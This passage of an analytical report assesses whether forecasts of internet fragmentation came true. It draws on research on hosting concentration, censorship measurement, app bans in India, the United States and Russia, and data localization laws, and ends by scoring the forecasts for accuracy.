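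The effects of censorship are visible in some countries' rankings. South Korea, Turkey, Vietnam and Russia have policies of censoring pornography, and none of the three largest pornography sites ranked in their top tens. Vietnam had a different pornography site in its top ten, so its policy had only partly worked.

Ruth and colleagues also used an algorithm to group countries with similar browsing habits. It produced 11 groups, mostly following language and geography, rather than the two large groups expected if the web were splitting into two camps. The groups were loose, averaging 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups.

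Chrome data covers little of what people do inside mobile apps, and the sample evidently leaves out mainland China, since Google could not have ranked first there. The study therefore can't rule out a split between China and everyone else, but it does count against a China-led group that reaches far beyond China.

### Who delivers the sites

A site open to everyone can still depend on one foreign company to deliver it. Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, measured which companies serve the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries. They score a country's concentration as S = Σ(aᵢ/C)² − 1/C, where aᵢ is the number of sites provider i serves and C is the total number of sites. The score is zero if every site has its own provider and close to 1 if a single provider serves them all. A provider with half the sites adds 0.25 to the score,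 while one with 5% adds 0.0025.

Thailand was the most concentrated country, with a score of 0.3548, and the American company Cloudflare served 60% of its top sites. Concentration does not measure dependence on foreign companies, so the study also measured the share of each country's top sites served by companies based there. That share was above half in only the United States and three other countries.

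| Country | Concentration score | Share of top sites served by domestic companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1358 | 92.1% |
| Iran | 0.0411 | 64.8% |
| Czechia | 0.0561 | 54.5% |
| Russia | 0.0554 | 51.1% |

American companies served the largest share of top sites in every country except Iran, Czechia, Russia, Hungary and Belarus. Czechia and Hungary belong to both the European Union and NATO, so reliance on local hosts is weak evidence of a country's politics.

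The closest thing to a bloc in the data centers on Russia. Russian companies served 33% of top sites in Turkmenistan and between 18% and 23% in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Belarus, but only 2% in Ukraine. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found a similar pattern in domain names. In Kyrgyzstan, 22% of top sites used Russia's .ru ending and 12% used the country's own. A shared language and Soviet history could explain most of this without any plan by the Russian government.

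There is no comparable Chinese group. The study classed Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, as a regional provider, while the two largest global providers were Cloudflare and Amazon. China itself also seems to be missing from these data, since it would surely have ranked among the most self-reliant countries if it had been included.

When the researchers repeated the measurement in May 2025, two years after the first, Russian companies' share in Russia had risen from about half to 56%, while the American share had slipped from 30% to 29%. Sanctions and Russian policy probably contributed, but the list of popular Russian sites had also changed substantially, so the shift may reflect existing sites switching hosts or Russians visiting different sites. Elsewhere, reliance on Cloudflare grew by 3.8 percentage points on average and fell in only four countries.

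Russia depends far more on foreign companies for certificates, the digital credentials browsers use to confirm they have reached the real site. Seven large companies, none of them Russian, had issued the certificates for 99.7% of Russia's top sites, the highest share of any country. After several Western issuers left in 2022, Russia set up a state issuer, but the major browsers never accepted its certificates.

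### Sites that turn visitors away

Companies also block visitors based on their location. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald et al., 2018) tested the world's 10,000 most popular sites from 177 countries and found that nearly every country was blocked by at least one site. Blocking rates were highest in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia, especially for banking and finance sites, probably because of American sanctions.

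Mobile apps vary even more. In *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps* (2022), Renuka Kumar and colleagues checked 5,684 popular Android apps in 26 countries and found that 3,672 were unavailable in at least one of them. In every country studied, developers had withheld apps far more often than governments had forced them out. Many of these decisions are commercial, based on licences, languages and costs, so a count of missing apps would overstate how much states are dividing the internet.

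Age limits are a newer reason the same platform differs between countries. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that 10 of 38 countries studied had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content by June 2026. Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025, and the platforms had removed around 5 million accounts by March. Indonesia followed in March, and its officials reported 4.7 million deletions by June. In the United States, 19 states had passed such laws, but lawsuits had put most of them on hold.

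These laws separate children from adults and leave platforms connected across borders, but the age checks they require differ by country. Turkey's parliament passed a bill in April 2026 that would run the checks through a government identity system and tie every social media account to a real name.

### Counting censorship, and a source of error

Vesteinsson's report is the latest edition of Freedom on the Net, a yearly index from the American non-profit Freedom House that scores countries out of 100 using 21 questions. Between June 2025 and May 2026, internet freedom fell in 16 of the 38 countries covered and rose in 8, which Freedom House called the sixteenth consecutive year of global decline. Only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries it rates as free (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*).

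The previous edition, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), recorded declines in 27 of 72 countries and gains in 17. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in 2026, so the fall from 27 declines to 16 does not show that conditions improved. The share of countries in decline rose from 38% to 42%, but that comparison is also weak because the remaining 38 countries were chosen for variety, not at random.

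The index also isn't a measure of fragmentation, because countries lose points for jailing people over posts or watching activists online, neither of which stops anyone from reaching a foreign site. The United States scored 73 partly because of surveillance and arrests of this sort. The report does describe some steps towards division. In July 2025, for example, Kyrgyzstan ordered all its internet providers to send international traffic through a single state company, which would make filtering much easier. The order was to last a year from August 2025, but the authorities proposed extending it when it ran out.

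Blocking is hard to measure directly. Researchers often send requests for forbidden sites into a country from outside and watch for forged replies, connection resets or a lack of response. Bhaskar and Pearce (2024) showed in *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally* that the result can depend on the path a request takes. When several routes are equally good, routers spread traffic across them using details unrelated to the requested site, such as the sender's port number. Some of those routes may pass through censorship equipment while others miss it.

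They built a tool that held these details fixed, then changed them deliberately. They repeated each test at least 30 minutes apart and kept only consistent results. In 17 of 21 countries, changing the route changed the censorship they observed. The effect appeared for 42% of the addresses tested, and tests using some combinations of sender address and port found up to twice as much censorship as others between the same two endpoints. Testing each site only once could therefore miss blocking, or make a change of route look like a change of policy. This matters most for fine comparisons between regions or years, and doesn't cast doubt on well-established blocks such as China's block on Facebook.

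### India's bans, 2020 onwards

On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash that killed 20 Indian soldiers, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, saying they threatened its sovereignty and security. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, its largest market abroad. By the end of the year India had banned more than 200 Chinese apps, and it banned another 54 in February 2022.

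The bans lasted, but they shut out particular companies and did not produce a separate Indian internet. Much of TikTok's audience moved to Instagram and YouTube, American platforms also used in other countries, and to a few Indian rivals. Some banned products later returned. The game PUBG Mobile came back in 2021 in an Indian version run by its South Korean owner, and the clothing retailer Shein came back in 2025 through a partnership with the Indian company Reliance.

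### The American dispute over TikTok

Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok and WeChat by executive order in August 2020, but courts blocked the orders and Joe Biden withdrew them the next year. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. Its supporters said they feared that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok was unavailable in the United States for less than a day that weekend, and then Trump, back in office, postponed enforcement several times.

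The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026. The American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture controls American users' data and content moderation, and it was to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. Americans and foreign users can still watch each other's videos.

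The TikTok dispute began with the threat of a ban and ended with national control over part of a shared platform, which makes TikTok restricted in the United States on the three-level scale. The outcome fits Mueller's idea of alignment, in which states want the flow of information to match their borders, better than a break between two internets.

### Russia's bans, 2022–2026

Russia went much further, blocking Facebook and Twitter in early March 2022, days after it invaded Ukraine, and Instagram soon afterwards. Western companies added to the divide by leaving, as Netflix did that month. Russia did not block WhatsApp or YouTube at first, probably because so many Russians used them and no domestic service could replace them.

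In August 2024 Russia also blocked the messaging app Signal, and in October it blocked the chat service Discord. YouTube became so slow that year that many people could barely use it. In August 2025 Russia restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September phones sold there had to come with Max, a state-backed messenger, installed. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp and started slowing down Telegram, which Russian officials and soldiers use heavily.

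Max, the social networks VK and Odnoklassniki, and state media are also on the white list of services that keep working during mobile internet shutdowns. This gives people a strong practical reason to switch, since they need an approved app to reach their family during an outage.

### VPNs and the case against a clean division

People in all these countries still reach blocked sites. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, so the local filter can't see which site the user is visiting. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) is a study of the market for such access in China, where users call the sellers "airports". Nobody knows exactly how many people use these tools, since users in the strictest countries have good reason to hide it.

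Governments are making VPNs harder to use. Authorities in 21 of the 72 countries that Freedom House covered had tried to block VPNs or similar tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*. In March 2026 Russia reportedly told internet providers to bar VPN users, and the research group RKS Global soon found that many mainstream Russian services were checking visitors for signs of a VPN. Iran instead rations access to the foreign internet through Internet Pro.

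VPNs only partly weaken the claim that a country has left the shared web, because a messaging app is useful only if the people someone wants to reach are on it too. A person in Shanghai with a good VPN still needs WeChat to talk to colleagues or pay for lunch. The network effects that keep the internet on shared protocols also keep people on a national platform once everyone they know has joined it.

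A better argument against division is that people in most countries use products from both the supposed American and Chinese camps. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021, and Chinese shopping apps such as Temu and Shein sell across Europe and the Americas. The same customers use Google and WhatsApp. These countries could still choose a side, but so far most of their users have been able to use both.

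### The verdict on platforms

In most of the world, platforms are shared but restricted. The largest reach nearly every country, but a growing number of governments ban particular apps, set age limits or demand control over data and content. India and the United States fit this pattern, even though both have acted against Chinese companies.

China's search, social networking, video sharing and messaging services are separate from foreign ones. Each has a complete domestic system, kept apart from its foreign counterpart by law and filtering. The separation dates from 2009 for social networking and video and from 2014 at the latest for search, so all three have lasted more than ten years and count as permanent splits. Unlike North Korea's public, people in China had used the foreign services before losing them. Under a stricter definition that reserves "separate" for systems technically unable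 to connect, this would be an extreme restriction instead, and the choice of definition considerably affects how the forecasts score.

Russia is moving the same way. Its social networks have been separate since 2022, when VK split from Facebook and Instagram, and messaging is close to separating too. Neither split can count as permanent before the 2030s, and a change of government or a peace settlement could reverse both. Even if they last, Russians would be using VK and Max rather than WeChat, so there would be three separate systems instead of the two Schmidt predicted.

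## Did data localization spread as forecast?

Instead of blocking a foreign platform, a government can require it to keep its users' data in the country. After the Snowden leaks, many people expected such data localization laws to spread. They did, although several governments enacted weaker rules than they had announced. It is less clear whether the laws stopped much data from crossing borders.

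### Three kinds of rule

The mildest localization rule makes a company keep a copy of certain records in the country but lets it send other copies anywhere. Britain's Companies Act of 2006 treats accounting records this way. It carries over an old rule for paper records, since auditors and tax officials need to see the books.

A stricter type of rule requires companies or public bodies to process the data only within the country. Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their data in the country, unless the storage technology they need isn't available there.

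The other common rule lets data leave only on certain conditions, without specifying where it must be kept. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Personal data can go to any country whose protections the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, the exporter usually needs a safeguard such as a standard contract that binds the recipient.

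Governments that only want to inspect records may not need data localization rules. Until 2015, Denmark required companies to store their bookkeeping records in the country. It then let them store the records anywhere, as long as Danish authorities could access them.

### Counting the measures

Cory and Dascoli (2021) counted 67 data localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. China had 29 of the 144, India 12 and Russia 9. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes such rules, published their report, *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost*.

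The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found fewer. techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* gives 92 measures in 39 countries by 2021. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) gives 96 in 40 countries by early 2023. The OECD's abstract for the published version gives 100, apparently because it includes four draft measures.

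| Count | Date | Measures | Countries | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 2017 | 67 | 35 | Explicit and "de facto" localization |
| ITIF | 2021 | 144 | 62 | Explicit and "de facto" localization |
| OECD | 2021 | 92 | 39 | Explicit localization only |
| OECD | Early 2023 | 96 | 40 | Explicit localization only |

The 2021 totals differ mainly because the OECD and ITIF define localization differently. The OECD counts a rule only if it explicitly requires storing or processing data inside the country. ITIF also counts rules that make transfers so costly or uncertain that firms store the data locally instead. Cory and Dascoli warned, for instance, that the GDPR might become the world's largest "de facto" localization system. ITIF's definition is closer to what companies experience, but applying it requires judging whether each law makes transfers that difficult.

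Both counts also depend on how governments write their laws. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) notes that one country may put many restrictions into a single law while another spreads them over several. Because the OECD used ITIF's list as one of its sources, agreement between the two counts would be weak evidence that they are accurate.

More than two-thirds of the 96 data localization measures the OECD counted combine local storage with a ban on transfers. This combination accounts for 91% of the measures in non-OECD countries but 35% of those in OECD countries. Only 32% of all the measures apply to the whole economy, and the rest cover areas such as banking, government records or telecommunications.

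### The newest figures

The newest global figures count countries rather than measures. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, report that by 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions had rules that limited or complicated sending personal data abroad. They rated the main privacy laws of 158 countries from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (the regulator must approve every transfer), and 71 countries scored 4, the GDPR's level, or higher. China scored 6, Russia 5, India 1 and the United States 0.

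A language model rated the laws. A human reviewer agreed with it on all 20 laws in a random sample, but under the two prompts that differed most, the model put laws on the same side of the GDPR line only 86% of the time. The ratings also leave out rules for single sectors, which account for much localization.

Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025) studied 14 jurisdictions in October 2025, including the EU, China, India and the United States, and found that eight required companies to store at least some personal data locally. In June 2026 the firm's *Global trends in regulating cross border personal data transfers* (2026) found that most of 14 jurisdictions restricted transfers unless a safeguard such as consent or a standard contract was in place. Conditions on transfers have therefore become normal, but strict localization still applies mostly to particular kinds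 of data.

### What governments announced and what they enacted

Brazil had the most famous localization plan after the Snowden leaks. In 2013 President Dilma Rousseff's government sought a clause in a pending internet bill that would let it force companies such as Google and Facebook to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Companies and many members of Congress objected, and the government dropped the clause in March 2014 to get the bill passed. The law instead applies Brazilian rules to data that companies collect in Brazil, wherever they keep it. Brazil has since adopted several localization requirements, according to the World Bank's *The fine line of data localization in digital trade*. But its central bank lets banks use cloud services abroad if the central bank has an agreement to exchange information with the foreign supervisor.

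India's drafts also got milder. A 2018 draft would have required a copy of all personal data to stay in India. The 2019 bill kept that requirement only for sensitive data, and the government withdrew the bill in 2022. The 2023 law allows transfers to any country the government hasn't restricted. Rules issued in November 2025 partly reversed this by letting the government name data that the largest companies must keep in India.

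India's strictest data localization rule came from its central bank rather than its privacy bills. In 2018 the bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. It later barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers until they complied.

Russia enacted a broad law and then enforced it unevenly. Since September 2015, companies that collect Russians' personal data have had to store it in databases in Russia, though they could also send copies abroad. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Facebook and Twitter didn't comply either, but a Moscow court fined each only 3,000 roubles (about $50) in 2019 and 4 million roubles (about $63,000) in 2020. Both stayed available in Russia until the wartime blocks of March 2022. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 tightened the law by banning companies from using foreign databases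 when they first collect the data.

China tightened its rules and then loosened them. From September 2022, a company needed a government security assessment if it had sent abroad the personal data of 100,000 people, or sensitive data on 10,000, since the start of the previous year. Foreign businesses complained that the requirement covered routine work. In March 2024 the regulator raised the threshold for ordinary personal data to a million people in a year, and it exempted transfers needed for things such as hotel bookings, online shopping and payroll. Operators of critical infrastructure still have to store personal and "important" data in China.

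### Europe, America and the bulk data rule

The EU's top court has twice struck down agreements that let companies move Europeans' data to the United States, and each time the EU and the United States have replaced them. The court struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. It struck down the 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. A lower EU court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

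Data kept flowing across the Atlantic after the EU's top court struck down two EU-US data-transfer agreements, because companies fell back on standard contracts. This was legally risky. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for moving Facebook users' data under such contracts.

The American rule on bulk data is newer and probably a better sign of where policy is heading. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has prohibited or restricted deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, for example, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule doesn't require anyone to store data in the United States, so it isn't localization in the OECD's sense. Americans' data can still go to Japan or Brazil, as long as it isn't passed on to the listed countries. A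 rule aimed at rivals is closer to what forecasts of two blocs describe than a rule that treats all foreigners alike.

The United States also opposes localization. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor who reviewed its latest report on trade barriers, thinks it wants to use bilateral pressure to roll back localization rules. By 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries banned localization, with various exceptions. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) argue in *The Digital Trade Data Heist* that these bans stop governments from regulating data in the public interest.

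### Did the rules reduce the flow of data?

The total capacity of the internet's international links grew about 29-fold between 2012 and 2026. It was 77 terabits per second in 2012, just before the Snowden leaks, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography (Cablefax, *Bad news good news for global internet capacity*). It reached 997 in 2022 (Datacentre Solutions, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*) and 2,259 by 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). Traffic grew at about the same rate as capacity between 2022 and 2026, so the new links were being used.

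Growth has slowed, from 40% in 2012 to 23% in 2026, but localization is unlikely to be the main reason. The rate had already fallen from 68% to 40% between 2008 and 2012, before most localization laws existed, and percentage growth usually slows as a network gets bigger.

Bandwidth is a poor test of localization because video takes up far more capacity than bank or health records. A country could keep every medical record at home and its international traffic would barely change. The total also leaves out much of the traffic on private company networks. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) attributes almost three-quarters of all international bandwidth use in 2024 to content and cloud companies. These companies also keep copies of content near users, which reduces cross-border traffic even where no law requires it. So the growth in bandwidth rules out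 a general retreat behind national borders, but it can't show that localization had no effect.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested whether companies build more data centres in a country after a law requires them to process data there. In most countries they found no increase. In countries whose industries sell mainly to final consumers, a third more data centres opened after a law at least as strict as the GDPR. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining data centres, which don't handle personal data, did not increase, so general subsidies or cheap power are less likely to explain the result. Some processing probably did move home, but mainly in this one group of countries.

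### What the DHL index measures

Researchers at New York University compile the DHL Global Connectedness Index, which compares international with domestic activity. *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) found that information flows are more globalized than trade, capital or people, and gained the most over two decades. Their growth has been slower and less steady since 2021. Altman and Bastian think political tension and restrictions on data flows "may now be meaningfully constraining" information flows.

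The slowdown is not good evidence for the forecasters, because the index does not measure data flows. Its information component covers visits to foreign news sites, joint scientific research, payments for intellectual property and international patents. A law about where banks store records would hardly affect any of these. DHL's description of an earlier edition also listed international internet bandwidth, but the 2026 edition does not. *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to less scientific collaboration between the United States and China.

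### How a rising total can hide a falling share

The overall index has hardly moved since 2022, and Altman and Bastian's *DHL Globalization Tracker* (2026), the October 2026 edition, reports a new high for globalization. But ties between rivals have weakened a lot. Across trade, capital, information and people, China's share of American flows fell by 42% between 2016 and 2025, and America's share of Chinese flows fell by 37%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its share of EU flows fell by 74%.

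These facts are compatible because trade between rivals is only a small part of the total. Direct trade between the United States and China was 3.6% of world goods trade at its peak in 2015 and 2.0% in 2025. Even if it ended completely, ordinary growth in other trade would make up for the loss within a year or so.

The amount of data a country sends to a rival can grow even as the rival's share falls. Suppose a country sends 100 units of data abroad, 20 of them to a rival. The total then grows to 227, matching the growth in bandwidth between 2022 and 2026, while the rival's share falls by 42%, from 20% to 11.6%. The rival now receives about 26 units, more than before. If the total had grown only to 150, the rival would receive about 17, fewer than before. Testing a forecast of blocs therefore requires both the share and the amount for each pair of rivals, not just world totals.

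A few countries also account for most of the shift in goods trade towards politically friendlier partners since 2021. Leaving out trade between the United States and China and all trade with Russia removes 89% of that shift. The allies on each side show no sign yet of separating in the same way.

### The verdict on data

Most of the world restricts cross-border data flows, but almost no country keeps its data separate from the rest of the world's. A typical rule allows transfers under certain conditions or requires one sensitive category of data to stay in the country. If the government lifted the rule, data would immediately start crossing the border again. Even China, which has the strictest general rules, approves many transfers and exempts others.

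In simulations with the OECD/WTO model, world GDP would rise by 0.18% if every existing data localization measure were removed and fall by 4.5% if every country banned all data transfers. These hypothetical scenarios allow only a rough comparison, but they suggest that current laws are much closer to an open system than to a closed one.

Those who expected localization laws to spread were right, and Russia's has lasted more than ten years. Data could still legally leave Russia throughout, so the law doesn't count as a permanent split. The United States and China are the pair to watch, since each now limits sensitive data going to the other. If they extended those limits to ordinary business data, the data layer would begin to separate between them, even if total flows kept growing.

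## How many of the forecasts came true?

Only four of the eleven forecasts in the register have reached their deadlines. Two came true in part and two failed. The other seven have between one and ten years left. Looser scoring of the same facts could give a much better result, so the scoring rules come next.

### Rules for scoring a vague forecast

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate old long-range forecasts had been, so that a grant-making foundation would know how far to trust its own. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, because the wording was often too vague to check, forecasters rarely said how sure they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. For example, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather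 forecasts" by 1988 can't be settled because "reliable" was never defined.

Most of the register is closer to the weather example, so these rules fill the gaps:

- A forecast counts if it has a number in the register. Hedged warnings ("a danger", "might") count as if the author expected the event. That is hard on careful writers, but leaving them out would cut the four forecasts that are due to two.
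- The author's own deadline applies if there is one. Everyone else gets ten years, up to the end of the calendar year. That includes authors who said a split was already under way, since they didn't say when it would be complete.
- A forecast of a split comes true if the layer is separate on the deadline, in roughly the places the author described. The split need not have lasted ten years, because nobody in the register promised a permanent one.
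- "Partly" means that the change happened in fewer places, or went less far, than the author's words imply.
- "Too early" means that the deadline is still ahead, however clear the trend looks.

Under the last rule, a forecast that the internet would hold together counts as wrong as soon as the internet splits, but it can't count as right until its deadline.

### The scorecard

| No. | Forecast | Layer | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
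|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Economist, 2010: a geographical and commercial splintering | Platforms, perhaps names | 2020 | Partly | China's main platforms were separate, but most countries still shared theirs |
| 2 | Kaspersky, 2013: national internets de-globalize the world | Not specified | 2023 | Did not | Some countries walled off platforms, but the world did not de-globalize |
| 3 | Bego, 2017: countries leave and build independent networks | Routing | 2017 | Did not | No connected country had left by then, and none has since |
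| 4 | Bego, 2017: governments pursue alternatives to American platforms | Platforms | 2017 | Partly | China was already doing so, but Russia's main push came years later |
| 5 | Mueller, 2017: technical compatibility survives | Routing, names, standards | 2027 | Too early | On course, since all three still work worldwide |
| 6 | Schmidt, 2018: a Chinese-led and an American-led internet | Platforms, infrastructure | 2028 at the earliest | Too early | China has its own platforms but leads no group of countries |
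| 7 | Guterres, 2019: two separate worlds | All | 2029 | Too early | The two powers limit each other, but most countries use both |
| 8 | *The Splinternet*, 2021: national walled gardens replace the shared internet | All, mainly platforms | 2031 | Too early | National rules have multiplied on platforms that most countries still share |
| 9 | Kohler, 2022: New IP stays marginal | Standards | 2032 | Too early | On course, since New IP has not spread |
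| 10 | Sullivan, 2023: the open internet disappears | Platforms | 2033 | Too early | Services differ more by country, but the open internet still exists |
| 11 | Hawkins, 2026: states divide the internet | Infrastructure, names, platforms | 2036 | Too early | The forecast is six months old |

Both "partly" verdicts are debatable. China had already blocked the largest American social platforms when The Economist published its briefing, so the magazine gets credit only for what came later, such as the loss of Google Search.

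If Bego's two forecasts had the standard ten years instead of the deadline in her series title, both would still be open. Her platform forecast would look better than it does now, because Russia has since blocked most of the big American services, but her network forecast would still look wrong with a year left.

The ten-year default also affects the hit rate. With a five-year default, six forecasts would be due. Mueller's would be right, Guterres's would be wrong, and the hit rate would be one in six.

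### What Schmidt's forecast needs by the end of 2028

Besides adding a date, the press made Schmidt's forecast firmer than he did. Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt, ex-Google CEO, sees US, China internet split* described one internet "run by China" and the other by the United States, but Schmidt had said "led", which is a weaker claim. In Conversations with Tyler, he mentions that one of his earlier books discussed the "balkanization" of the internet at some length.

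China having its own platforms can't be enough to prove him right, because it had them before he spoke. The forecast needs followers. A fair test would be whether, at the end of 2028, at least 20 of the roughly 60 Belt and Road countries meet three conditions:

- Most people there use Chinese platforms for search, video or messaging.
- The main American platforms are blocked or unusable.
- Chinese companies host more of the popular sites than American companies do.

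The number 20 is arbitrary, but the world is far from any similar number. American companies hosted the largest share of popular sites in all but five of the 150 countries measured, and none of those five relied mainly on China.

Schmidt expected China's commercial success to draw other countries in, but that process is too slow to change 20 countries in just over two years. Countries would change faster if the American or Chinese government forced them to choose, for instance if the United States cut off American cloud and app services to countries with Chinese-built networks. Unless something like that happens, his forecast will almost certainly fail on the 2028 reading. The 2033 and 2038 readings allow more time.

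### Hit rates by layer, strict and loose

Four forecasts are too few to divide by layer, so the table below also scores all eleven as if their deadlines had passed on 5 December 2026. Only a separate layer counts as a split on the strict reading, while a restricted layer also counts on the looser one. The table counts only full hits and lists each forecast once, under the layer it is mainly about.

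| Layer | Forecasts | Due, strict | Due, looser | All, strict | All, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and names | 3, 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Standards | 9 | None due | None due | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Platforms | 1, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Several or unspecified | 2, 7, 11 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 11 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

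Loosening one definition raises the overall hit rate from 18% to 64% and changes the platform forecasts from all wrong to all right. But Mueller is no longer right under the looser definition, because Iran and Russia restrict routing. He would object that filtering has nothing to do with technical compatibility.

Three forecasts fail either way. Kaspersky claimed that the world would de-globalize, Bego claimed that countries would leave, and Guterres described two economies with separate currencies and trade rules as well as separate internets.

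The looser count gives too much credit to the people who predicted a split. GZERO Media (2018) noted that China began filtering web traffic in the 1990s, so on the geographical reading, the split Schmidt forecast had already existed for about 20 years. The other five split forecasts that become hits under this count also described existing conditions, since governments were already restricting platforms when each author wrote.

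On the strict reading, both forecasts that came true were that something would not change, which is often easy to get right. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons or see their borders change over as long as 25 years. One of their baselines always predicted no change. Specialists on nuclear weapons comfortably beat this baseline over 10 and 25 years, so careful people can do better than assuming no change. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists. Mueller and Kohler deserve some credit for saying "no" when many people were saying "yes", but less than they would for foreseeing a change.

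None of the numbered forecasts in the register is mainly about data localization. The popular prediction that data localization laws would spread did better than most of the forecasts in the register, so including it would make the forecasters' record look better.

For comparison, *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes how Arb Research scored hundreds of predictions by three science fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. All three rates fall within the 18% to 64% range for the internet forecasts, so the comparison can't rank the internet's forecasters above or below the writers. Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. The six split forecasts that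 pass only on the looser reading would probably get a 1 or a 2.

### The Brier score

A hit rate ignores confidence. Someone who is right half the time did well if they claimed 50% and badly if they claimed 90%. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

(f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25, so that is the usual score to beat. The score for several forecasts is the average of their scores.

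Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

Nobody in the register gave a probability, so their forecasts have no Brier scores. Guessing the probabilities from their wording doesn't work, because the scores would depend on the guesses. If Schmidt's forecast turns out to be wrong, for example, his score will be 0.36 if "most likely" meant 60% and 0.16 if it meant 40%.

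In Pew Research Center's 2014 survey, 35% of respondents expected significant changes for the worse by 2025 in how people get and share content online. Pew asked them to compare 2025 with what "globally networked people" could do at the time. Their answer looks like the better one, since by 2025 Russians had lost several of the largest American platforms and shutdowns worldwide had reached a record. But a Brazilian or Japanese user could fairly say that sharing was as easy as ever.

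If we treat 35% as the group's probability that things would get worse, its score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42 if they did and 0.35² = 0.12 if they didn't. Lower is better, and a coin flip scores 0.25 either way, so the group did clearly worse than a coin in the first case and clearly better in the second.

The 35% is a share of people, though, and the same share fits an average belief anywhere from 17.5% to 67.5%. The score changes a great deal over that range:

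| Average belief that things would get worse | Score if they did | Score if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We therefore can't tell from the survey whether the respondents did better than a coin flip, even if we are sure what happened by 2025. The two statements from the 2005–06 survey have the same weakness, but their outcomes are clearer because neither came true. The prediction of perfect interoperability with cheap access for all scores 0.31 (56% agreed), and the prediction of blurred borders scores 0.27 (52% agreed). Both scores are slightly worse than a coin flip would get.

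Some of the written comments were more accurate than the vote. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who taught at Stanford, expected governments to "become more skilled at blocking access to unwelcome sites", and they did. Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina noted that media usually come under control as they mature, but predicted that "this time it will be different".

### How likely is a split in routing, going by the record?

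The register shows how accurate the forecasters were. A base rate instead measures how often the event itself happens. In the 25 years since 2001, the internet has never split into groups of countries that can't exchange traffic. We can use that record to estimate the chance of such a split in the next ten years.

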